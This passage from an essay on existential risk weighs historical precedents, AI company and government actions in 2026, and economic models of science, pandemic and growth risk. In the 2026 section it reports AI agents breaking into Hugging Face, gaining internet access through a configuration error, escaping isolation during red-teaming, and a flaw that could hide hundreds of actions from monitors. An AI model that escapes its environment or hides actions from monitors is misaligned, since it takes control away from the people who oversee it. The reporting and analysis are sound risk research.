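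| Smallpox | 1967: the World Health Organization steps up its eradication campaign | 1977: the last natural case | Almost 11 years |
| False missile alarm | 26 September 1983: Soviet satellites report five American missiles | The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reports a false alarm | Minutes |
| Covid-19 | January 2020: scientists publish the virus's genome | December 2020: Britain authorises a vaccine | 11 months |

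The ozone treaty is the best precedent for optimists, because governments acted on a scientific warning before the damage became severe, and the ozone layer is now slowly recovering. The damage built up gradually enough that they could take 13 years to act. Few companies made CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, came to support international limits once it expected to sell substitutes. The treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out, which gave them a reason to join. Scientists could also detect violations by measuring the air. In 2018 they reported new emissions of a banned CFC, later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and then saw the emissions fall.

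Some of this carries over to AI, since only a handful of companies train the most capable models and they depend on a few chip suppliers. But these companies have no harmless substitute that would earn them as much, and nobody can detect a secret training run by sampling the air. Engineered pathogens are harder still to police, because making one takes far less equipment and many more people could work on it.

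Smallpox was well suited to eradication. Its rash made cases easy to find, it had no animal host, and a vaccine had existed since 1796. Somebody designing a pathogen could avoid all these weaknesses. The eradication campaign does show that rivals can cooperate, because the Soviet Union donated a large part of the vaccine during the Cold War. But the Soviet Union was also secretly developing smallpox as a weapon, so this cooperation didn't prevent an arms race in artificial diseases.

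Petrov had only minutes to decide. He reasoned that a real attack would involve more than five missiles, and he was right to distrust the satellites, which had mistaken sunlight on clouds for launches. His decision supports keeping people in charge of weapons, though depending on one officer's judgement is uncomfortable. Governments took longer to respond to the earlier Cuban missile crisis. Washington and Moscow agreed to set up a hotline in June 1963, eight months after it. A hotline helps two governments that control their own weapons and might misread each other, but it would be less useful against AI systems that neither of them controlled.

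Covid-19 shows that societies can be excellent at developing vaccines but poor at containing a virus. Scientists had studied related coronaviruses and new vaccine methods for years, and governments paid for factories before they knew which vaccines would work. Containment failed almost everywhere, and the World Health Organization estimated about 15 million excess deaths by the end of 2021. New Zealand eliminated local transmission for a time in 2020, helped by being a remote island country and closing its border early.

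Faster vaccines could not have made up for that failure. In early 2020, Covid-19 cases doubled about every three days in places that had not yet imposed restrictions. At that rate, cases would double 33 times in a hundred days, enough in principle to turn one case into more than eight billion. A real epidemic slows as it runs out of people to infect, but a vaccine that takes a hundred days would still arrive too late unless people had slowed the spread by other means.

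Both sides can find support in these cases. People responded well when the danger grew slowly or when they had prepared for something similar, but they relied on individual judgement when it came suddenly. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks AI is advancing too fast for existing institutions. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he writes that AI models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of it at major AI companies within four years. Governments took more than three times as long to agree to limit CFCs.

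### What companies did in 2026

The warnings of 2026 were unusually clear, and some came from within AI companies. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that society might need a way to buy time. They said that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and that the world lacks the technical and political tools to slow down together.

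That same month, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. About five weeks later, OpenAI had paused its frontier training and moved resources to safety (Heath 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). In September, another research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI paused again, this time for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, it had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them move between systems and reach the live internet, and OpenAI fixed them before resuming training on 1 October.

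This is close to what Crawford recommends, since engineers looked for the next failure before it did any harm. But the agents found ways to communicate across the barriers meant to isolate them, the same kind of weakness that OpenAI had tried to repair in July. In a separate review, METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitors. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the groups had not verified the repairs.

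In February Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages dangerous models, and dropped a promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). But it also withheld its Mythos model from general release between February and June. By Amodei's account, Anthropic probably gave up much of a several-month lead by doing so.

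On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model, the long first stage of building it, from November to at least January. The company wanted to improve the model's alignment and protect it better against theft. It has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving more than a hundred others, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). It will also try out a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model for research meant to make later models more capable.

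The six-week delay to pretraining may postpone dangerous capabilities very little, because smaller-scale research continues. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Lifland uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate a median postponement of only two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. Waiting 14 days after every improvement would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants Congress to require would postpone it by about two months, and would postpone AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are medians of very wide distributions, from a model that already predicts rapid progress. Delaying a large training run could matter more if computing power limits research more than Lifland assumes.

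Outsiders also have trouble checking the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that Anthropic is the only source for both the original date and the new one. In October, Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its public share offering. The author accepts that the company delayed something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. But Anthropic released new models in September and November, and its shares rose by about 7% on the morning of the announcement. Index fund purchases may explain some of that rise, but investors evidently didn't treat the delay as a serious cost.

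### What governments did in 2026

On 29 September, 11 weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, President Trump and executives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI. The companies agreed to monitor their models in training and in use, have an internal team check the controls, bring in an outside auditor, and put an independent board committee in charge. The accord is voluntary and one page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains that it does not appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method.

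The companies agreed to deadlines later, at a meeting on 3 December. They would form their teams and hire auditors by the end of the year, and have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* adds that the board committees will "aim" to meet by that January date to review compliance.

Leaders of AI companies have asked for stricter regulation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls for laws requiring risk assessments, outside testing, waiting periods and independent evaluators with roughly the same access as employees. He also wants a government agency to be able to block the training of a dangerous model as well as its release. OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, and companies would have to prove their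 safeguards before each new level. But Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprinted Axios column, reported no new laws and no real enforcement in the 11 weeks after Amodei's first essay. It also quotes David Sacks, a White House adviser, who calls Amodei's plan regulatory capture because large companies can afford the fixed costs and small ones can't. Companies can gain from rules that hurt their rivals, so a request for regulation is weaker evidence of danger than a sacrifice would be.

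Binding rules exist elsewhere but are limited. In August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand information, evaluate a model, fine its maker up to 3% of worldwide turnover and order the model off the European market. Days earlier, the European Union had postponed the act's rules on high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). California has required large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act will take effect in January 2027. These state laws mainly require disclosure, and a company could obey them while building something very dangerous.

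Relations between the United States and China followed a similar course. In September the two governments agreed to a dialogue on AI. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* says the dialogue aims to set up a direct channel for reporting serious incidents and to share good testing practices. In November, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that people must always take part in military decisions that involve AI, the safeguard that Petrov provided in 1983. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called this a major achievement, but the agreement appears in no written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Three days before the meeting, the United States had tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips. Bessent said that competition for the lead would continue, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions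 should involve humans, Bessent says*.

### Two readings of the year

An optimist can read all this as society correcting its mistakes. The most serious incident did limited damage, and OpenAI let outsiders investigate it and publish what they found. Two leading companies delayed their work. On 12 September, the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours (Berkowitz 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). By the end of the month, six companies had accepted outside audits. By comparison, the ozone treaty took 13 years. Crawford, who opposes giving an agency the power to approve models, might not count the lack of a federal law as a failure.

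Amodei has a theory of why this might continue. When people join Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he tells them to say so to the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, competition can spread good habits as well as bad ones. He rejects the idea that AI carries a fixed probability of disaster, and thinks people can make the risks "very small" with the right choices. Mowshowitz complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. Even if people could make the risk very small, forecasters have to allow for the chance that they won't.

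To a pessimist, the measures are voluntary and late, and competition can undo them. If each of the six companies had an 80% chance of keeping a costly promise, and they decided independently, all six would keep it only 26% of the time. In practice, if one company broke the promise, others would be more likely to do the same. Amodei himself argues that only a law can ensure that everyone complies. He rejects a complete halt, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Because of the same rivalry, Lifland wants an immediate pause in AI research while America and China negotiate. He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead over China.

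Both sides could have predicted most of what happened. People who trust societies to correct their mistakes would have expected a limited accident to lead to investigations, repairs and outside checks within months, while those with less trust would have expected alarm, promises and no binding limit on training in the United States. Carlsmith's estimate already allows for recalls and new laws after early failures, so these responses alone give him little reason to lower it.

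The surprises are more informative. Pessimists should be surprised that Anthropic delayed a major training run without waiting for its rivals to do the same, unless the delay really cost as little as its share price suggested. Optimists should be surprised that OpenAI's agents kept finding ways around their isolation after a summer of repairs. Together these events favour a mixed view, in which companies find and fix faults quickly but have trouble preventing new ones while they race.

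That view supports a low estimate of risk if failures remain as limited as July's, and a high one if an early failure could be final. The deadlines at the end of December and January will test whether companies keep easy promises. It would be a harder test if an auditor found a serious fault in a company's best model while a rival was about to release a better one. The European Commission could order the faulty model off the European market, but nobody could use the accord to stop the company from training it or using it internally.

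## Engineered pandemics and the returns to faster science

Engineered pandemics account for about a fifth of the difference between Ord's estimate of existential risk and the superforecasters'. They are also where the two movements' concerns conflict. Biological research has given people vaccines and longer lives, but it may eventually let a small group make a virus much worse than any natural one. If science as a whole speeds up, both the benefits and the danger come sooner.

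*The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2023) is the fullest attempt so far to weigh the benefits of faster science against the risk of engineered pandemics in a single model. Matt Clancy is an economist with ties to both movements. When 80,000 Hours interviewed him, he ran Open Philanthropy's grants for innovation policy and was a senior fellow at the Institute for Progress. He began the project thinking that faster science was obviously good.

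Clancy published the first version of his report in December 2023 and a revised one in May 2024. In the first, he estimated that a dollar spent on science does about 220 times as much good as a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year, according to his forum summary, *Report on the Desirability of Science Given New Biotech Risks*. In the second, he prefers a figure of about 60. The added death rate at which the dangers would cancel out the benefits also fell, from 0.2–0.5% a year to 0.13–0.15%. He still concludes that faster science is probably good.

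### A one-year pause in science

Clancy compares two hypothetical futures. In one, science carries on as usual, and in the other it stops everywhere for a year and then resumes. The difference in total human welfare is the value of a year of science. Clancy uses the comparison to estimate whether a little more science would do good or harm, assuming that the extra research is about as useful and as dangerous as the average.

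He measures the welfare of a living person in year t as

u(t) = 2 + ln(y_t / y_0),

where y_0 is average income today and y_t is average income in that year. A healthy year at today's income is therefore worth 2 units. A 1% rise in income adds about 0.01, so a healthy year for one person is worth as much as a 1% rise for 200 people.

New technology raises income per person by about 1% a year in his model, and a one-year pause in science would cut that to 0.75% for one year. Everyone would then be about 0.25% poorer in every later year than without the pause. He bases this estimate mainly on patents, about a quarter of which cite scientific research directly, while many others build on inventions that do. For health, he credits science with 56% of the recent rise in life expectancy, so a year's pause sets medical progress back by about seven months.

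These losses would take a long time to appear. Clancy allows 20 years for a discovery to become a technology in rich countries and another 54 for the technology to reach the average person in the world. An engineered virus could cross borders within weeks, so in the model the dangers of new science come decades before most of its benefits.

Clancy gives future people's welfare the same moral weight as ours, but he doubts that anyone can predict it for long. He assumes a 2% chance each year that the world changes so much that past trends stop being a guide. Most of that is the chance of transformative AI, and the rest covers extinction from other causes and a major break in economic growth. If n(t) is the population, total welfare while current trends last is

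V = Σ 0.98^t × n(t) × u(t).

The discount rate also counts against science, because a benefit that arrives in 74 years gets 22% of the weight it would get today, while a harm in 15 years gets 74%. Clancy chose the rate partly for that reason, since the tournament forecasts imply that the annual chance of such a change is well under 1%.

### Turning forecasts into a death rate

Longtermists use "time of perils" for a period of high risk from any technology, but Clancy uses it only for biological dangers. In his model it begins in 2038, when many more people become able to engineer a virus. From then on, everyone's annual chance of dying is higher by a fixed amount, d, until the world changes in one of the ways described above. A one-year pause in science delays the start by a year, which is valuable because transformative AI might arrive first and remove the danger.

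To estimate d, Clancy used medians from the 2022 tournament.

| | Superforecasters | Biosecurity experts |
|---|---|---|
| Chance by 2100 of an engineered pandemic that kills over 1% of humanity | 4% | 10.25% |
| The same chance, if current trends last until 2100 | 4.2% | 14.6% |
| Annual chance before the time of perils | 0.04% | 0.18% |
| Annual chance during it | 0.08% | 0.58% |
| Added annual death rate (d) | 0.0021% | 0.0385% |
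| Annual risk of extinction during it | 0.00016% | 0.023% |

The second row is higher than the first because some forecasters expect AI to transform the world, or some other disaster to end it, before a pandemic can happen. To estimate deaths, Clancy assumes that pandemics killing between 1% and 10% of humanity kill 2% on average, and that larger ones short of extinction kill 20%. The superforecasters' d is equivalent to one extra pandemic as deadly as Covid was in 2021 every 48 years, and the experts' d to one every two and a half years.

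The figures in the table look more precise than the evidence behind them. Only 14 biosecurity experts took part. Both groups expected the annual risk to rise after 2030, but the rise was smaller than the usual spread of their answers, so Clancy calls it weak evidence that a time of perils is coming. Both also expected the risk to fall again after 2050, but Clancy keeps it constant, which makes science look slightly worse.

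### Returns if civilisation survives

Clancy explains the result with a parable about a parent. The time of perils will begin on the day her child is born, unless she pauses science for a year. Without the pause, the child faces an extra risk d of dying and losing a lifetime's welfare, U. If the child dies there will be no grandchild either, so the expected loss is 2dU. The benefits of science arrive late and go only to the grandchild, whose lifetime welfare rises by 0.125% through higher income and 0.261% through longer life. The parent should be indifferent when

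2d = 0.125% + 0.261%,

or d = 0.19%. Both groups' forecasts are well below that.

The full model produces a similar result. Clancy ran it with two accounts of health. In the simpler one, medical progress keeps the population growing at a higher rate indefinitely, so the model counts many people who would otherwise never have existed. In the more realistic one, which he prefers, the number of births is the same in both futures and further gains in life expectancy get harder to achieve. The returns below compare a dollar spent on science with a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000.

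| Forecast of added deaths | Return, simple health model | Return, realistic health model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 331 | 69 |
| Superforecasters | 326 | 68 |
| Biosecurity experts | 239 | 48 |

In the realistic model, the return falls to zero when d is 0.13%, about 60 times the superforecasters' figure and more than three times the experts'. At that level, engineered pandemics would kill about as many people every year as Covid did in 2021. Assuming the time of perils starts immediately instead of in 15 years makes little difference. So as long as civilisation survives, someone can accept the more alarming forecasts and still want faster science.

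### Returns if civilisation might end

An extinction would also destroy whatever came after the present era, and the calculation so far leaves that out. Call the benefit of a year of science B, the value of the later future F and the annual extinction risk during the time of perils d_x. With p = 0.98 as the chance that current trends last another year, the net value of a year of science is

B − d_x × F × (1 − p) / (1 − p(1 − d_x)).

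For risks this small the final fraction is very close to 1, so science breaks even when F is roughly B/d_x.

We can calculate B from Clancy's figures. The world spends about $357 billion a year on science. A dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 adds 1/50,000 of a unit of welfare. At a return of 68, a year of science therefore adds 68 × 357 billion / 50,000, or about 485 million units. Eight billion people at 2 units each enjoy 16 billion units a year, so a year of science is worth about 0.03 years of humanity's present welfare, or 11 days.

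Dividing 0.03 by the superforecasters' extinction risk gives a break-even value of about 19,000 years. Science is a good bet for anyone who thinks the later future is worth less than 19,000 years of life as it is now. With the experts' forecasts the benefit is smaller and the risk 143 times as large, and the break-even value falls to 95 years. (In the simple health model the two figures are about 91,000 and 470.)

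The same arithmetic gives the highest extinction risk a person should accept for a year of science, which depends on how much they value the later future.

| Value of the later future, in years of present welfare | Break-even extinction risk per year | Better choice on the superforecasters' forecast | Better choice on the experts' forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.06% | Science | Science |
| 1,000 | 0.003% | Science | Pause |
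| 10,000 | 0.0003% | Science | Pause |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000003% | Pause | Pause |

In the middle two rows, the choice depends entirely on whose forecast is right. In the first and last rows, the value a person gives to the future determines the choice regardless of the forecast.

### How many people could make a pandemic virus

The risk depends on how many people can make such a virus and how likely each of them is to try. If 10,000 people can make one and each has a one in a million chance of trying in a given year, there would be an average of one attempt a century. If a million people can make one, the average would be one a year.

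Clancy cites a 2014 book by Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who found that the main obstacle to biological weapons had been the difficulty of the research, and that getting the materials mattered less. Scientists learn many techniques by working beside someone who already knows them, and advanced projects increasingly need teams of specialists. A terrorist would have to recruit such a team in secret, and very few people with the right skills want to commit mass murder. Clancy worries that an AI tutor could replace some of the training and some of the colleagues.

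Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this in a laboratory. AI models already outscored experts on written tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting, but the few earlier hands-on studies were very small or very short. In the summer of 2025, the researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to work with AI models or with internet access alone. In the main result, 5.2% of the AI group completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group, which was not a significant difference.

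The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks. Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but their range runs from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62. Small gains could matter in a long project, since an independent 1.4-fold improvement at each of three steps would make success at all three 2.7 times as likely. So few people in either group finished that the trial could easily have missed an effect of that size.

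The result is good evidence against the claim that chatbots had turned beginners into capable virologists by mid-2025. It is weaker evidence about late 2026, because the models have since improved a great deal and people have become better at using them. It also doesn't show how much AI helps people with some laboratory training, who are fewer than novices but start much closer to being dangerous.

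AI companies can't wait for a trial of every new model. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. OpenAI took a similar precaution that July and was still applying it to new models in February 2026. Neither decision meant the company had found that its models would let a novice succeed. This caution is compatible with the trial's result, since a company may reasonably add safeguards even when the chance of serious help is only 5%.

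### How deadly a pandemic could be

Experts and superforecasters disagree even more about how deadly an engineered virus could be than about whether somebody will release one. On Clancy's reading of their forecasts, the experts thought a large engineered pandemic was about seven times as likely in a given year during the time of perils, and about 20 times as likely to cause extinction if it happened (3.9% against 0.2%). Multiplying the two ratios gives the 143-fold gap. On AI, the two groups disagreed mainly about whether a catastrophe would happen at all.

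No pandemic has come close to killing everyone, but natural viruses are limited evidence about engineered ones, because evolution doesn't select a virus for killing as many people as possible. Anyone who thinks extinction from an engineered virus is likely has to believe that someone could make, and would want to make, a virus that reaches even remote communities.

Clancy thinks there is about a three in four chance that the superforecasters are closer to the truth. One reason is that the participants who best predicted other people's forecasts tended to give low estimates of risk. Another is that the most worried participants seemed pessimistic about everything. Participants in the top third for concern about AI put the chance of a global catastrophe from asteroids, volcanoes and other natural events by 2100 at 0.14%, compared with 0.01% among those in the bottom third. AI has little to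 do with asteroids, so general pessimism is a plausible explanation. Clancy thinks that pessimists are more likely to become experts on catastrophe, whereas forecasting tournaments correct people who are too optimistic.

He also looked at an earlier set of expert forecasts, from a 2014 project on biological attacks by particular groups between 2013 and 2022. The midpoints of the experts' estimates add up to 2.75 attacks, and only one seems to have happened. This is only slight evidence against the forecasts, because if attacks occur independently and 2.75 is the right average, there is still a 24% chance of seeing one or none.

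Clancy adds that the two groups had exchanged arguments before they made their final forecasts. That is true of the figures for pandemics that kill more than 1% of humanity. But the extinction figures, which matter most in his model, come from the separate survey after the tournament, and the participants never debated them.

### How fast defences improve

Clancy expects scientists to respond quickly once engineered pandemics become an obvious threat. The US National Institutes of Health spends more on diseases that kill more Americans. Its institute for infectious diseases received large budget increases in the 1980s, because of AIDS, and again in the 2000s, when the government feared bioterrorism. During Covid, researchers began more clinical trials than their response to other diseases would have predicted for a threat of that size, and about one in 20 new scientific papers was soon about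 Covid.

Defenders also have more resources than attackers. New technologies are expensive at first, so governments and large companies can use them before small groups can. Defenders can recruit openly and ask experts around the world to check their work. Early access favours defence as long as the technology stays expensive for long enough for defenders to prepare. If AI makes it cheap sooner, they have less time.

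Most people survived Covid, so the strong scientific response to it is also limited evidence of how well science would handle a virus that could end civilisation. But the tournament's participants thought a survivable engineered pandemic much more likely than one that ended civilisation, so a survivable one may well come first and serve as a warning.

In the model, the present era has a 2% chance of ending each year, so the time of perils lasts 50 years on average. Starting this period a year earlier adds about a fiftieth to humanity's exposure. To compensate, faster science has to improve defences enough to cut the annual extinction risk by about 2%. By Clancy's estimate, a year of science normally reduces ordinary mortality by only 0.26%, about an eighth of that. Faster science would look much better if it also ended the danger sooner, for instance through defences that worked against almost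 any virus. Some economists' growth models suggest that it could.

It may also be too late for a pause to help. If scientists have already published everything an attacker needs to know, and attackers lack only AI good enough to help them use it, slowing biology now would not delay the danger. In the model, faster science then does no harm, so even someone very worried about engineered pandemics would have no reason to slow it. With the experts' added death rate, the return in the simple model then rises from 239 to 305.

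### Criticisms of the model

Much of the criticism of *Report on the Desirability of Science Given New Biotech Risks* on the effective altruists' forum was about the value of the future. One reader objected that a constant discount rate makes people in the distant future count for almost nothing. At a rate of 1% a year, someone living 10,000 years ago should have preferred a slightly better meal to the existence of our whole civilisation. Others replied that nobody 10,000 years ago could have predicted how their choices would affect us, and that the discount rate reflects this ignorance.

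The objection applies to only part of the model. Clancy discounts ordinary benefits and deaths by 2% a year, and a lower rate would make the benefits of science larger. When he adds extinction, he lets readers choose the value of the later future and suggests a discount rate as one way to choose it. On his assumptions about income, a rate of 1.4% a year corresponds to a value of 95 years, and a rate of 0.05% to 19,000 years. At 0.2%, which another Open Philanthropy report used, the future is worth about 1,750 years. That value favours science under the superforecasters' forecast and a pause under the experts' forecast.

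The same reader thought even 100,000 years was an easy threshold to pass, because people may settle space and become thousands of times as numerous. Clancy accepts the arithmetic and writes that a one in a trillion chance of colonising the galaxy could outweigh the benefits of science. But he is reluctant to base policy on models that extend so far beyond experience.

His conclusion depends heavily on this reluctance. He gives a one in four chance that the experts are right about the danger, an even chance that a pause could still delay it, and an even chance that faster science would not reduce it. Multiplying these gives about a 6% chance that faster science isn't worth the extinction risk, so he concludes that it is very probably good. But in expectation, a 6% chance of the experts' extinction risk equals a risk of about 0.0014% a year. At that level of risk, faster science breaks even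 if the future is worth about 2,000 years of present welfare, and many longtermists value it far more highly. They could accept all of his odds and still prefer the pause, unless they expected faster science to do as much good in the cases where it reduces the danger.

The largest omission is AI. In the model, AI may end the present era, but a pause in science changes neither when it arrives nor how dangerous it is. Another forum reader asked why Clancy had left AI out, since the tournament's participants thought it more dangerous than engineered pathogens. Clancy told 80,000 Hours that academic science isn't the main force behind AI, whereas the life sciences are a very large part of academic science.

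That is a reasonable defence of a model about research grants. It works less well for broader policies. Clancy gives admitting more skilled immigrants as an example of a reform that speeds up science in general, but many of those immigrants would work on AI. He also undermines the defence in the same interview, when he says that large language models were made possible by two harmless developments. Video games created demand for chips that do many calculations at once, and the internet filled up with text.

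Including AI could change the result a great deal. The superforecasters put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.38% from AI and 0.01% from engineered pathogens. If a pause in science delayed both dangers by a year, and the risk from AI followed the same pattern over time as the risk from pathogens, the model's extinction risk would be 39 times as high. The break-even value of the future would then fall from 19,000 years to about 500, even on the more optimistic forecast.

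## Whether growth and targeted safety work raise or lower the risk

A forecaster may give a low estimate of risk because they expect other people to work to keep it low. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe this century is 8% if companies and governments make little further effort, and 2% if they try hard. Someone who is 90% sure they will try hard should forecast 2.6%, while someone who thinks there is a 50% chance of this should forecast 5%. But if people see the 2.6% forecast and decide the work is unnecessary, the risk rises to 8%.

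The effort can matter much more than that. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a leading company from the point where AI fully automates programming to the point where it outdoes top experts at nearly all intellectual tasks. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, bases the scenario on the AI Futures Project's judgements. The chance of irreversibly losing control of AI in this scenario is 75% if the company goes at full speed, and 8% if it first puts all its computing power into safety research and that research works just well enough to keep the monthly risk under a fixed limit. A campaigner could quote the 75% and an optimist the 8% even if they agree on everything in the model.

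### Growth as a way out of danger

Safety costs money, so people may buy more of it as they get richer. Leopold Aschenbrenner used this idea to argue for faster growth in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* (2019), written when he was a summer fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He argued that faster growth raises the risk at first but improves humanity's chances in the long run. In *Securing posterity*, published in Works in Progress, he wrote that people will give up much more to prevent deaths than they would have a century ago, because they are richer and value life more. Clancy cites the argument in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) as a reason why faster growth might be worth its short-run dangers.

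Aschenbrenner then developed the argument with Philip Trammell, an economist at Oxford. Open Philanthropy and the Centre for Effective Altruism supported their work, so this case for acceleration came from within effective altruism.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, start with a world in which the annual hazard depends only on the level of technology, A. If people spend 20 years at a level that carries a hazard of 0.5% a year, they face a risk of about 10%. If they get through it in ten years, they face about 5%. Adding up the hazard over all levels gives

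X = ∫ δ(A) / (dA/dt) dA,

where δ(A) is the hazard at each level and dA/dt is the speed of progress. The chance of surviving for ever is e^(−X). If the hazard never falls towards zero, X is infinite and catastrophe is certain at any speed. If it does fall far enough, going faster makes X smaller. Stopping is the worst choice, because people then live with the present hazard until it kills them. Even going back to the technology of 1924 would mean living through the nuclear standoffs of the past century again.

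This doesn't explain why the hazard should ever fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main model therefore lets a government trade consumption for safety:

C = A × x and δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β.

Here A is the most that people could consume, x is the share of it they do consume, and δ̄ is a constant. They give up the rest for safety, for example by banning a risky product or paying to detect pandemics. If α is 1 and β is 2, doubling A doubles the hazard if x stays the same. But if people consume only as much as they did before, x and the hazard both fall by half, since 2 × (1/2)² = 1/2.

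The result requires β to be greater than α, because otherwise people could not make themselves safer without getting poorer. It also requires people to value extra consumption less as they get richer. Economists use γ to measure how quickly that value falls. When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare. When γ is higher, each doubling adds less than the one before, and welfare cannot rise above a ceiling, however rich people become. Humanity has a chance of surviving for ever only if γ is greater than 1, because otherwise people never spend enough on safety. Economists typically estimate γ to be between 1 and 2, but they base this on choices about saving and ordinary risks, not extinction.

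Under these conditions, the hazard rises while people are poor and falls once they are rich. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's illustration, the hazard is 0.1% a year today and starts to fall in about 25 years, and humanity has a 65% chance of surviving forever. Their parameters imply a risk of roughly 13% over the next hundred years, which is not far below Ord's one in six. Someone can therefore accept their case for growth and still estimate that existential risk is high.

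Growth also has a modest benefit in the illustration. If all technology jumped ahead by ten years today, the chance of survival would rise by about 0.7 percentage points. A programme that cut the hazard by about 8% for the next hundred years would raise it by the same amount.

### Where the case for growth fails

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument applies when every kind of technology speeds up together. Suppose instead that protective tools and policies multiply the hazard at time t by 1/t², on a timetable that growth does not affect, while other technology multiplies it by t^k. The hazard is then proportional to t^(k−2). If k is below 1, the total hazard over all time is finite and humanity may survive, but if faster progress pushes k above 1, the total is infinite and catastrophe is certain.

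That matters for AI, a single technology advancing much faster than most others. In *AI acceleration*, James Pethokoukis, a writer who favours faster growth, concluded from the paper that "Slowing AI progress may be the biggest risk of all". The model supports this only if AI speeds up protection at least as much as it speeds up danger. Aschenbrenner had warned a few months earlier that an international race to superintelligence would create extreme risks. He and Trammell also say they are not arguing against regulating risky technologies, since strict regulation is one of the main ways wealth makes people safer in their model.

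Trammell and Aschenbrenner also assume that governments choose the best policy for their citizens. A commenter on the 2019 draft, in the forum thread *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, objected that countries build dangerous weapons because they fear conquest, no matter how rich they are. The race between AI companies in 2026 suggests that competition has a similar effect on them. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that a severe and lasting failure of policy could reverse their result.

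Thorstad considers an early version of the argument the best case for a time of perils. But according to a forum *Summary* of his paper *High Risk, Low Reward*, he objected that it blamed the danger on consumption, when technology is the more likely cause. The 2024 version makes the hazard depend on technology, and its authors think this meets his criticism.

Faster progress also gives less protection if the danger comes from developing new technology rather than living with existing technology. If ten experiments each carry a 0.5% chance of catastrophe, the total risk is about 5% whether they take ten years or twenty. More generally, if the annual risk is proportional to the speed of progress raised to the power ζ, then without any policy response, going faster lowers the total risk when ζ is below 1, leaves it unchanged when ζ equals 1, and raises it when ζ is above 1.

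A good policy response raises that threshold, because people have a stronger reason to take precautions when more experiments run at once. However, this assumes that one precaution protects against many experiments, which is true of monitoring sewage for new viruses but not of safety equipment that each laboratory has to buy separately.

The 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, by Trammell and Aschenbrenner, qualifies their earlier claim about speed, concluding that the growth rate with the lowest risk "is typically positive and may easily be high". A passage from that version, which appears in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), explains that there can be a best speed, beyond which the risks of experimenting outweigh the benefit of escaping existing dangers sooner. As long as the world already faces any such danger, the best speed is above zero. The model can't be used to determine whether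 AI is now moving faster or slower than that.

Even if growth is safer than stagnation, there may be better options. One commenter in the forum thread *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to x risk and growth* suggested flattening the risk curve by spending more on safety without slowing growth, which is what most people worried about existential risk try to do. They also questioned whether continued growth is best if the risk is low now but will later peak at a very high level.

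### Jones on how much risk to accept

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, studies a world in which people can stop using AI and be perfectly safe. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, supposes that AI raises growth to g = 10% a year and carries an annual extinction risk of δ. Using it for longer is worthwhile as long as

δ × v < g,

where v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. For Americans today v is about 6, since a year of life is worth around $250,000 and average consumption is around $40,000. With an annual risk of 1%, the cost is 6% and the benefit is 10%, so people should use AI. With a risk of 2% the cost is 12%, and they should shut it down immediately.

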